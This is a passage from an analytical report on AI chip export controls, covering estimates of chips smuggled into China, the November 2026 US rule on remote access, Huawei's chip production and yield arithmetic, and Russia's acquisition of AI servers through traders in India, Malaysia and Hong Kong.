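| H100e, Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI counts 23 per cent more chips than the others but 47 per cent more computing power. The gap in computing power is wider mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer chips, with B200s and B300s making up about half of the total in 2025. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available restricted chip on the Chinese market, which supports this assumption.

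The three estimates roughly agree on the order of magnitude, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its own estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

### Renting instead of smuggling

These totals exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects such remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

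Renting servers can be as useful as owning them for a company that wants to train a model, but the difference matters to a government trying to limit a rival's hardware. A smuggled server is beyond American reach once it arrives. A rented one stays in a country whose government can inspect it, the operator can cut off the customer, and the rental leaves contracts and bills. In a war or a serious crisis, China would probably lose access to the rented machines and keep the smuggled ones.

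It is hard to tell from a finished model where the chips used to develop it were located. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. If he is right, the chips could have been in a hidden server hall in China or in a rented one in Malaysia.

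Until late 2026 most lawyers thought that renting computing capacity was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules did not cover it, because it was a service and nothing was shipped to the user. An October 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. In May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese company's overseas branches. The clarification did not cover foreign-owned data centres with Chinese customers.

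### The rule of November 2026

The new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It creates two licence requirements, one based on who uses the chips and the other on where they go.

The first applies to suppliers who know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies from China or another restricted country more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and the rule also covers Macau. Whether a customer is covered depends on where it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

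The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre begins to serve such customers years after it bought its hardware, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. If they don't, BIS may restrict their future supplies. Officials will judge applications case by case.

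The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing one customer's work among them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Access through a middleman also counts. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to know that the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

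The second licence requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the US government receives monthly reports on the shipments. If the rule had been in force in 2024, Company-1 would probably have needed a licence for every server, unless the company was in one of the Southeast Asian countries that the rule leaves out. An official would then have had a reason to ask what Company-1 planned to do with $2.5 billion of hardware. But Company-1 allegedly deceived Super Micro, and it might have lied on a licence application as well.

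The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed such a bill, but the rule came out before the bill had become law. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule had banned these rentals all along. That position is hard to reconcile with its request to Congress.

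By July 2025 the Commerce Department had a draft of the rule that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The final version followed 16 months later, and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Agencies do not usually say this about their own rules, and the wording probably reflects the dispute over Megaspeed.

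### First reactions

Reuters reported on 12 November, before the rule appeared, that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres while they still could. This makes the first months of data hard to interpret, because a jump in rentals just before a deadline is a poor guide to normal demand.

Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. These disclosures could be as useful for monitoring as the American licences, because power use is difficult to fake for long. If a centre reported 10,000 processors but used only enough electricity for 6,000, it would need to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, such as chips that have not been installed yet.

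Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centre operators the right to ask who their customers' customers are. The law firm also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period. Shipments already in transit had a grace period of only 30 days.

### Nvidia's reply and the case against controls

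Before the charges against Liaw, Chang and Sun, Jensen Huang had said in general terms that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. But Sun has since admitted to taking part in a conspiracy to smuggle servers containing Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia checks some customers. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of diversions. Staff on such a visit can confirm that the servers work that day, but not that they will stay there.

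Nvidia argues more broadly that restrictions hurt the United States. It lobbied against limits on remote access, saying they would backfire, and Huang has repeatedly argued that the United States would benefit if Nvidia sold more chips in China. The history of the H20 chip gives this view some support. Smuggling grew when Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, and grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July.

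But China then restricted imports of the H20, so the United States could not have replaced the smuggling just by allowing sales. The smuggled chips were also mostly better than the H20, and a buyer who wants B200s may not be satisfied with a weaker chip, even if it is easy to order.

Critics of the controls can also point to Epoch AI's middle estimate, that a third of China's computing power was smuggled. If that is right, the controls did not keep the chips out. They did make them more expensive, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price, and they may have reduced the number that China got. In the same estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, which implies that China had about 9 per cent in all. Any figure for what China would have had without the controls is a guess, and people who disagree about the policy tend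 to guess differently.

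## China's own chip production and how outsiders measure it

Chinese companies that rely on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips could lose their supply if American enforcement improved. Chips made in China carry less of that risk. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but it has relied on foreign parts, including millions it obtained from Taiwan through another company. Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 have ranged from under 300,000 chips to a few million.

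### From design to server

Huawei designs its own AI chips, but has to fit the designs to what Chinese factories can make. A chip does its calculations on a die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a larger wafer. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes an Ascend 910 processor as two dies that share eight stacks of memory. In the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, each die covered about 665 square millimetres. Huawei cut this to about 400 in the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because smaller dies are more often made without a flaw. The 950 does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

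Lithography machines use light to print circuits on a wafer, layer by layer. Export controls keep the most precise machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker, therefore uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend processor takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

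SMIC can now make dies in volume, but it still depends on foreign machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the United States tightens its controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. American machines got through as well. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over allegations that it had sent SMIC about $126 million worth of equipment through South Korea.

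High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part. The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. China's total stockpile came to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce these stacks in quantity, so Huawei appears to have built one version of its new chip, the 950PR, around slower memory similar to the kind used in phones. This memory works well enough when a model processes a prompt, but less well when it generates an answer.

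Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a base called an interposer. China is relatively strong at packaging because foreign companies have sent chips to its assembly firms for decades. But one bad connection can waste every part in the package. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), which models a chip similar to one of AMD's, assumes that 99 per cent of attachments succeed. At that rate, about 90 per cent of packages with two dies and eight memory stacks would work. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Huawei's packages work.

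Huawei is most competitive when it assembles chips into large systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 processors across 16 racks, and it plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 processors by the end of 2026. However, Patel and colleagues believe TSMC has made the network switches for these machines too, on orders from shell companies.

### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC says it has shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to heise online's *Surprise*. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found an Ascend 910B made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI accelerators. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) first reported this on 22 October.

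TSMC's customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm. TrendForce relays reports that a third party ordered the dies and shipped them to China, where other companies packaged them into AI processors. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), but heise online noted that the company had reportedly been selling systems with the chip to companies such as Baidu since 2022.

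Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said his sources told him that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to the export trade journal WorldECR (2025). Lennart Heim of the RAND research institute put the number closer to three million, according to the South China Morning Post. Patel and colleagues put it at 2.9 million, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. By comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is under half a million.

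Epoch AI dates the purchase to 2024 and values it at roughly $500 million. If that date is right, the teardown exposed the purchase within the year. Heim's count covers dies made over "recent years", so some may have gone unnoticed for longer. TSMC stopped the shipments, but Huawei already had the dies. Notebookcheck reports that analysts who opened a 910C in 2025 again found TSMC silicon, this time with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same as the one from 2024, so Huawei was probably still using its existing stock.

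Sophgo was a pass-through company, like the firms that Richard Müller set up to buy computers for the Soviet Union. But Müller bought finished machines that anyone could order, while Sophgo ordered dies that TSMC made to the hidden customer's design. Factory staff who knew what an Ascend die looked like might have recognised the order.

In response, the US government wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires chip factories to check more carefully who is behind an order. The rule refers to another Biden-era regulation, and the journalist Alper reports that soon after President Trump took office, his administration said it would not enforce that regulation. This cast doubt on the foundry rule as well. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, the resulting loophole "remains open today". In August the chairman of the House committee on China,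 Moolenaar (2026), asked BIS whether it had found any chips that had slipped through.

In April 2025, TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had paid it, but that is probably wrong. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) notes that BIS called the Applied Materials penalty its second-highest ever. The disk-drive maker Seagate had already paid a larger one, $300 million, in 2023, so a $1 billion fine for TSMC would have put Applied Materials third.

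### What outsiders can see

Teardowns give the firmest evidence, but they cover very few chips. A teardown can show who made a chip's die and memory, and sometimes roughly when they were made, but other chips of the same model may have come from a different factory.

Analysts can use trade records to add up the chipmaking machines that China imports, much as Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre studied German machine tools in the 1930s. But the importer's name does not reliably show which factory is using a machine, because machines can be moved after they arrive. Allen's sources said that Huawei had transferred American equipment between Chinese companies.

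Sellers' accounts sometimes reveal more than customs data. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from restricted memory sold to China. To estimate how much was smuggled, Epoch AI divides the revenue above the normal level by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. An extra $100 million would represent 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 52,000 910C chips. The jumps could have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who publicised the scheme, believe it had stopped by September 2025.

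Huawei's own statements are useful mainly when they are unflattering. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its September 2026 conference the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The admission is easier to believe than the new date. Financial forecasts offer another check. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. If it sold 1.5 million chips, the average price would be $8,000, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI guesses for the better version of the 950. The other models may be much cheaper, Huawei may keep many chips for its own data centres, or one of the figures may be wrong.

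### From wafers to chips

The most common method estimates chip output from the number of wafers a factory uses. Suppose SMIC uses 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and, after allowing for waste around the curved edge, holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. That makes 17.2 million dies a year. If half of them work, Huawei gets 8.6 million good dies, enough for 4.3 million chips at two dies each. If 80 per cent of those pairs survive packaging, it gets 3.4 million chips.

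The weak point is the assumed yield, the share of dies that work, because the answer rises or falls in proportion to it:

| Dies that work | Good dies per wafer | Finished chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 1.4 million |
| 35% | 50 | 2.4 million |
| 50% | 72 | 3.4 million |
| 70% | 100 | 4.8 million |

Analysts can narrow the range of possible yields with a simple model. If flaws are distributed randomly across the wafer, the share of dies without any is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the average number of flaws per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. That implies 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, which would give a yield of 35 per cent for the Ascend 950 and 18 per cent for the larger die of the 910C. Both estimates depend on the assumed yield of the phone chip. At the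 0.1 flaws per square centimetre that *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* assumes, about two-thirds of the 950's dies would work.

The same model explains why Huawei shrank its dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields about 14 good dies of the old size or 50 of the new size. Although each new die is smaller, together they provide twice as much working silicon.

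The number of wafers is uncertain too. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives fewer than 20,000 wafers for all of China, apparently also per month. The sources may define "advanced" differently, and capacity is not the same as output. Huawei's AI business also doesn't get all the wafers, because SMIC uses the same production lines for phone chips and for Cambricon, a rival designer of AI chips.

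If an Ascend chip takes eight months to make, wafers that enter the factory after April do not become chips until the following year. An analyst who multiplies December's capacity by twelve will badly overstate a growing factory's output for that year.

Checking whether a claim is physically possible also helps. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month. Even with a perfect yield, 20,000 wafers would produce only about 1.6 million 910C dies, so Patel and colleagues presumably meant millions a year.

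Estimates based on dies give only an upper limit on chip production, because each AI chip also needs memory. If Huawei had dies for 2.4 million chips but memory for only 1.5 million, it would have to store the leftover dies.

### The estimates for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI therefore bases its 2026 estimate on memory. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips: 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs mostly from the old stockpile, 240,000 of the better 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory. The Wall Street Journal's sources gave the same total, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

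| | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | All Ascends in 2025; in 2026, only those that Chinese memory could supply |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 | about 600,000 | Only the 910C |
| Wall Street Journal's sources | about 750,000 | about 1.5 million | All Huawei AI chips |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All Ascends |

Much of the disagreement arises because sources count different things. For example, Bloomberg reported a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, which is enough for up to 800,000 chips at two dies each.

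Patel and colleagues published their low figure in September 2025, before Huawei began selling a chip with slower memory. They had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for the leading models. Their figure for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory looks close to Epoch AI's 240,000, partly by coincidence. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks, for chips that need eight each. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate need only four, so that estimate implies about a million stacks, plus any that Huawei loses in packaging.

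Epoch AI points out that its total matches the Wall Street Journal's. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of each total is the same 750,000 chips that Huawei reportedly plans to make. If Huawei misses that target, both totals are too high.

The highest figure reportedly influenced a policy decision. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), press reports said that the White House approved H200 sales to China partly because it expected Huawei's capacity for the 910C to rise to "a few million" in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated output, as opposed to capacity, at 430,000 910Cs. If the government mistook capacity for output, it may have thought Huawei a much closer competitor than it was.

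Counting chips also obscures how much less powerful Chinese chips are than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but that they will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns that analysts tend to measure what is easy to count, which leads them to alternate between praising and condemning export controls.

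### Did the controls slow Huawei or spur it?

Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. They note that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on memory but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is good evidence that the memory controls hurt China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, says the controls force Chinese designers to use factories in China instead of better ones abroad. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites figures that put Chinese production capacity at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

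The five million figure is a high estimate of the damage, though. It assumes that SMIC would have given far more of its wafers to Huawei's AI chips, and its baseline is a forecast of 300,000 that now looks much too low.

Those who think the controls spurred Chinese production can cite Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment, which rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had called companies traitors for refusing to use Chinese chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are now set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats.

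China would have developed some of its chip production without the 2022 export controls, because its government already wanted a domestic chip industry. But the controls gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers help Huawei improve its software, which is still years behind Nvidia's.

The two views are compatible, because output can fall short now while investment speeds up later growth. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that the main problem with Chinese AI chips was a shortage of production capacity. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and ease considerably after about five years. Epoch AI is less hopeful. Even in its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

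For now, the evidence that export controls slowed Huawei is stronger than the evidence that they backfired. Huawei used Taiwanese dies and Korean memory in its best chip of 2025 because Chinese factories could not supply enough of either. The argument that the controls backfired depends mostly on factories that China has yet to build or fill, and those factories will need machines that other governments can still refuse to sell.

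## Russia since 2022: AI hardware through traders in third countries

Russia's chip industry trails far behind China's, so Russia has to import its most powerful AI hardware. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has had a policy of refusing licences to send advanced chips to Russia, and the European Union has its own bans. Russian importers therefore buy from traders in places that have not joined the sanctions, mainly China and Hong Kong, but also India.

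### The servers from Mumbai

On 27 October 2024 Bloomberg News reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drugmaker in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August. They were worth $300 million, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024). Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of the servers, all with Nvidia H100s. At eight chips each, those 998 would hold about 8,000 H100s.

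Bloomberg found the shipments in commercial databases of trade records, which also suggest that the servers went from Malaysia through India to Russia. Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia* reports that at least 834 of the servers had Malaysia listed as their origin, and that 1,407 servers of the same model entered India from Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*, Dell's Indian subsidiary first obtained them from Malaysia. The numbers are consistent with this route, but only matching serial numbers would prove that the same machines made both journeys.

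Shreya's founder set it up in Moscow in 1995 to distribute medicines, according to Hindustan Times' *Amid western sanctions on Moscow, Indian firm exported Nvidia AI chips*. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* notes that the company also owed money to Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that serves the arms industry. Bloomberg found that Shreya sold Russia about $22 million worth of medicines between January 2022 and August 2024, while its server exports over five months were worth more than 13 times as much.

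That mismatch would have stood out to anyone looking for diversion, but Indian customs officers had no legal reason to look, because India has not joined the Western sanctions. This may also explain why the records were so clear, since Shreya had no need to hide the servers from Indian customs.

Three days after the report, the U.S. Department of the Treasury responded with sanctions on Shreya and on a Russian wholesaler it called "Mein Chein", apparently the company that Bloomberg named as Main Chain. The Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) confirmed that Shreya had sent Russia advanced servers designed for AI, but put the company's technology shipments since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars", far below Bloomberg's $300 million. The Treasury may have counted only the shipments it could document itself. Neither figure shows who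 installed the servers, because the importers were trading companies.

An American official told reporters that Washington had been "very direct and blunt" with India about such trade, according to the Deccan Herald. The sanctions had little effect on Shreya's original business, because Americans could still trade medicines with the company, according to OFAC (2024), the Treasury's sanctions office. The last of the servers in Bloomberg's data had left India about two months before the sanctions.

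### An advertisement for 80 servers

TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes a more recent offer, found by WireScreen, a firm that analyses Chinese corporate records. The seller, Foshan Runli Technology, is a Chinese hardware dealer with a Russian-language channel on the messaging service Telegram. WireScreen counted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips there since November 2025. On 12 October 2026 Runli offered 80 servers, each with eight Nvidia B300s, which it said were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong.

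If the servers existed, their 640 chips would equal roughly 1,600 H100e, a fifth of what Bloomberg traced to Shreya. But advertised servers may never be delivered. Dealers can offer goods that they plan to find once a customer has paid, and two dealers can advertise the same stock.

Trade records show that Runli has supplied Russian firms with chips and servers since about 2023, and sent some of them from Hong Kong. The records do not include the processors' maker, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence about Runli's customers is stronger. One customer was PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics firm that says it fills state defence orders. The EU sanctioned PSK Patriot in October 2026. Runli had also advertised rugged laptops for "military and special projects".

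When the new American licensing rule took effect in November, Runli warned its Telegram readers that they could no longer count on legally re-exporting servers held in Malaysia or Hong Kong. American rules had never allowed dealers to send these servers to Russia, but a dealer now needs a licence even to sell them to someone else inside Malaysia. The rule does not affect servers that have already reached Hong Kong.

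WireScreen did not suggest any link between Runli and Nvidia, and Nvidia has not commented.

eTeknix's *Nvidia B300 Servers Banned in China Are Being Sold Openly* reports that dealers in Shenzhen said their regular customers included Russians and Iranians. The technology channel Gamers Nexus published a message in which a Chinese factory asked an American company for H100s and H200s on behalf of Russian clients. The company refused. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) describes court cases about Nvidia chips "and other restricted tech" going to China and Russia, but this does not mean that the Nvidia chips went to Russia.

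### What a recovered part proves

Ukraine can examine the electronics in weapons Russia fires at it, a source of evidence that monitors of China lack. On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced that specialists had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. A Jetson is a small computer module that runs AI models inside robots, cameras and other machines. The agency said the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. According to Dagens PS's *Nvidia-chip hittat i rysk kryssningsrobot trots sanktionerna*, the module was part of an optical targeting system and could have helped the missile recognise and follow a target.

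Russia must have acquired the module between its manufacture and the missile's launch, which sets fairly firm limits on the date. Nvidia began producing this model only after leaving the Russian market in 2022, so the module did not come from stock it had sold there before the war. Volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská rozvědka* cites a report that the module was made in March 2025. If so, it went from the factory to a Russian missile in under 17 months. But the manufacturing date comes from a single outlet, and nobody has independently confirmed the Ukrainian find.

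The route a part took is harder to establish. The maker may be able to identify the first buyer from a serial number, but investigators then need the records of every later reseller. Nvidia said that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it cannot track its products after a sale. Investigators have had more success with some other parts. The Treasury said that Ace Electronic, a Hong Kong company, exported American radio transceivers to Russia in 2023 that later turned up in Orlan-10 drones. Investigators probably needed trade records as well as wreckage to make that link.

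Ukrainian military intelligence has catalogued 5,816 foreign-made components in 202 Russian weapon systems, an average of about 29 each. The catalogue is good evidence that Russian weapons depend on foreign electronics. It does not measure import volumes, because one entry can represent a single chip or 100,000 of them. It also covers only parts used in weapons. An H100 used to design a missile stays in a data centre, so searching wreckage will not reveal it.

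### Why small modules are harder to control

The version of the Jetson in the missile can do up to 157 trillion simple operations a second. An H100 can do about 25 times as many on the same measure. The Jetson would be nearly useless for training a large model, but it is fast enough to pick out a vehicle in a video image. Ukrainian sources had already reported Jetsons in two types of Russian attack drone, the V2U and the Shahed MS001.

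The cheapest modules in the range cost $249. A thousand of them, enough for a thousand missiles, would fit in a small van and could cost less than a single B300 server. They need no large building, power line or cooling plant, so they lack most of the signs that reveal a data centre. American controls on data-centre chips do not cover them, so dealers in many countries can buy them freely, although sending them on to Russia still breaks American rules.

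Screening Jetson orders would also produce far more false alarms than screening orders for AI chips does. Most people who buy a few dozen Jetsons are building robots or teaching students, and a Russian agent's order would look much the same. Governments can trace modules recovered from missiles and press the dealers who sold them, but only after the missiles have been fired. The inspectors' methods in Iraq would help little because they relied on counting large items at known sites.

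### How much AI computing Russia has

The trade records show the minimum that one supplier delivered. If Bloomberg's figures are right, Shreya's servers alone gave Russia about 8,000 H100e in 2024. Russia's total would also include older machines, purchases from other traders and any capacity that Russian companies rent abroad. China had about two million H100e at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right. Even if Russia had ten times what Shreya sent, it would have only about 4 per cent of China's computing power.

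Eight thousand H100s could still train a large 2024 model in just under five months. But WireScreen says that Russia is not developing frontier models and that advanced chips there mainly serve the defence industry.

A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, particularly if the importers divided the servers among many customers, but it is probably not the whole explanation. In its headlines, the Swedish business site Dagens PS blames a lack of "chips and brains" for the failure of Russia's AI ambitions, and says that Russia has paused new data centres because it cannot afford them. Headlines are weak evidence for ranking the shortages of chips, talent and money. But money must matter more as clusters grow, since the $300 million that paid for Shreya's servers would buy only about 300 B300 servers at the Chinese black-market price of April 2026.

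### Do sanctions on electronics work?

The New York Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods sent to Russia from 2022 to 2024. They came from more than 6,000 companies and were worth almost $4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*. The average shipment was worth only about $5,000, so inspectors would have had to check a great many shipments to stop much of the trade.

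Traders also replace companies faster than governments can list them. In April 2023 the Commerce Department blacklisted two Hong Kong suppliers, Allparts and Avtex. The Treasury found that companies linked to each had registered a replacement one week earlier. The Wire China (2023) traced six related chip traders through ownership records, addresses and website registrations, and found that only two were under sanctions. Richard Müller also replaced companies in this way to buy computers for the Soviet Union.

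At least four of the companies in the New York Times investigation shared one apparently unoccupied office in Hong Kong, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production via shell cos* (2024). To counter traders like these, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced in October 2024 that it was blacklisting four addresses as well as 40 companies and other entities (*Commerce Targets Illicit Procurement Networks Supplying Russia's Military*, 2024). A trader at a listed address can no longer escape the blacklist by changing its name, but it can rent another office. In February 2026, ICIJ (2026), an international network of investigative journalists, reported that unsanctioned traders in Hong Kong and mainland China were still supplying Russia with European electronics.

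Supporters of sanctions argue that sanctions make the war more expensive. The Treasury, which has an interest in showing that its policy works, says Russia increasingly relies on "complex and expensive" schemes. Reuters reported in 2024 that illicit flows of chips to Russia had slowed. The $4 billion spending figure is also ambiguous, because if sanctions double the price of a part, the same spending buys half as many.

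A higher price matters more for some parts than for others. Cybernews' *Russia smuggles in sanctioned Western tech disguised as sex toys* describes a shipment of 10,000 industrial chips to Russia from a Shenzhen company that presents itself as a maker of sex toys. The chips cost $17,214, or about $1.70 each. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) gives an American price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s.

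| Purchase | At the reported price | At double the price |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 industrial chips | $17,000 | $34,000 |
| 1,000 of the cheapest Jetsons | $249,000 | $498,000 |
| 1,250 B300 servers (10,000 AI chips) | $690 million | $1.4 billion |

An arms maker would hardly notice the first increase and could easily afford the second, but the third would add about $700 million to the cost of one cluster. Higher prices alone are therefore unlikely to keep cheap electronics out of Russian missiles, but they could limit how many large clusters Russia can build.

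The price in China had reached about $1 million by April 2026, and a Shenzhen dealer later asked for about $3 million. Russian buyers may pay a different price. Shreya's servers cost an average of about $270,000 each, close to the ordinary price of such a machine in 2024. If the declared values were accurate, sanctions had added little to what the buyer paid.

The trade data also indicate that pressure on China and Hong Kong might have the most effect. Sayari, a trade-data company, found that the two sent more than 80 per cent of Russia's high-priority dual-use imports in the first five months of 2023. The historian Chris Miller put China's share of Russia's chip imports at 88 per cent by value for the first half of that year. Those figures are more than three years old. If the pattern has lasted, stricter enforcement in India or Malaysia would close useful routes for AI servers but would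 not affect most of the trade in ordinary chips.

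## Licensed purchases: the United Arab Emirates and Armenia

Russian importers buy through traders because the United States refuses to license the sales. The United Arab Emirates and Armenia asked for AI chips openly and accepted American conditions. Armenia lost a war with Azerbaijan in 2020, and Azerbaijan took the rest of the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. Iran attacked the Emirates in 2026, while the country was building its largest data centre. Much more information is public about the Emirati purchase than about the Armenian one.

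### The campus in Abu Dhabi

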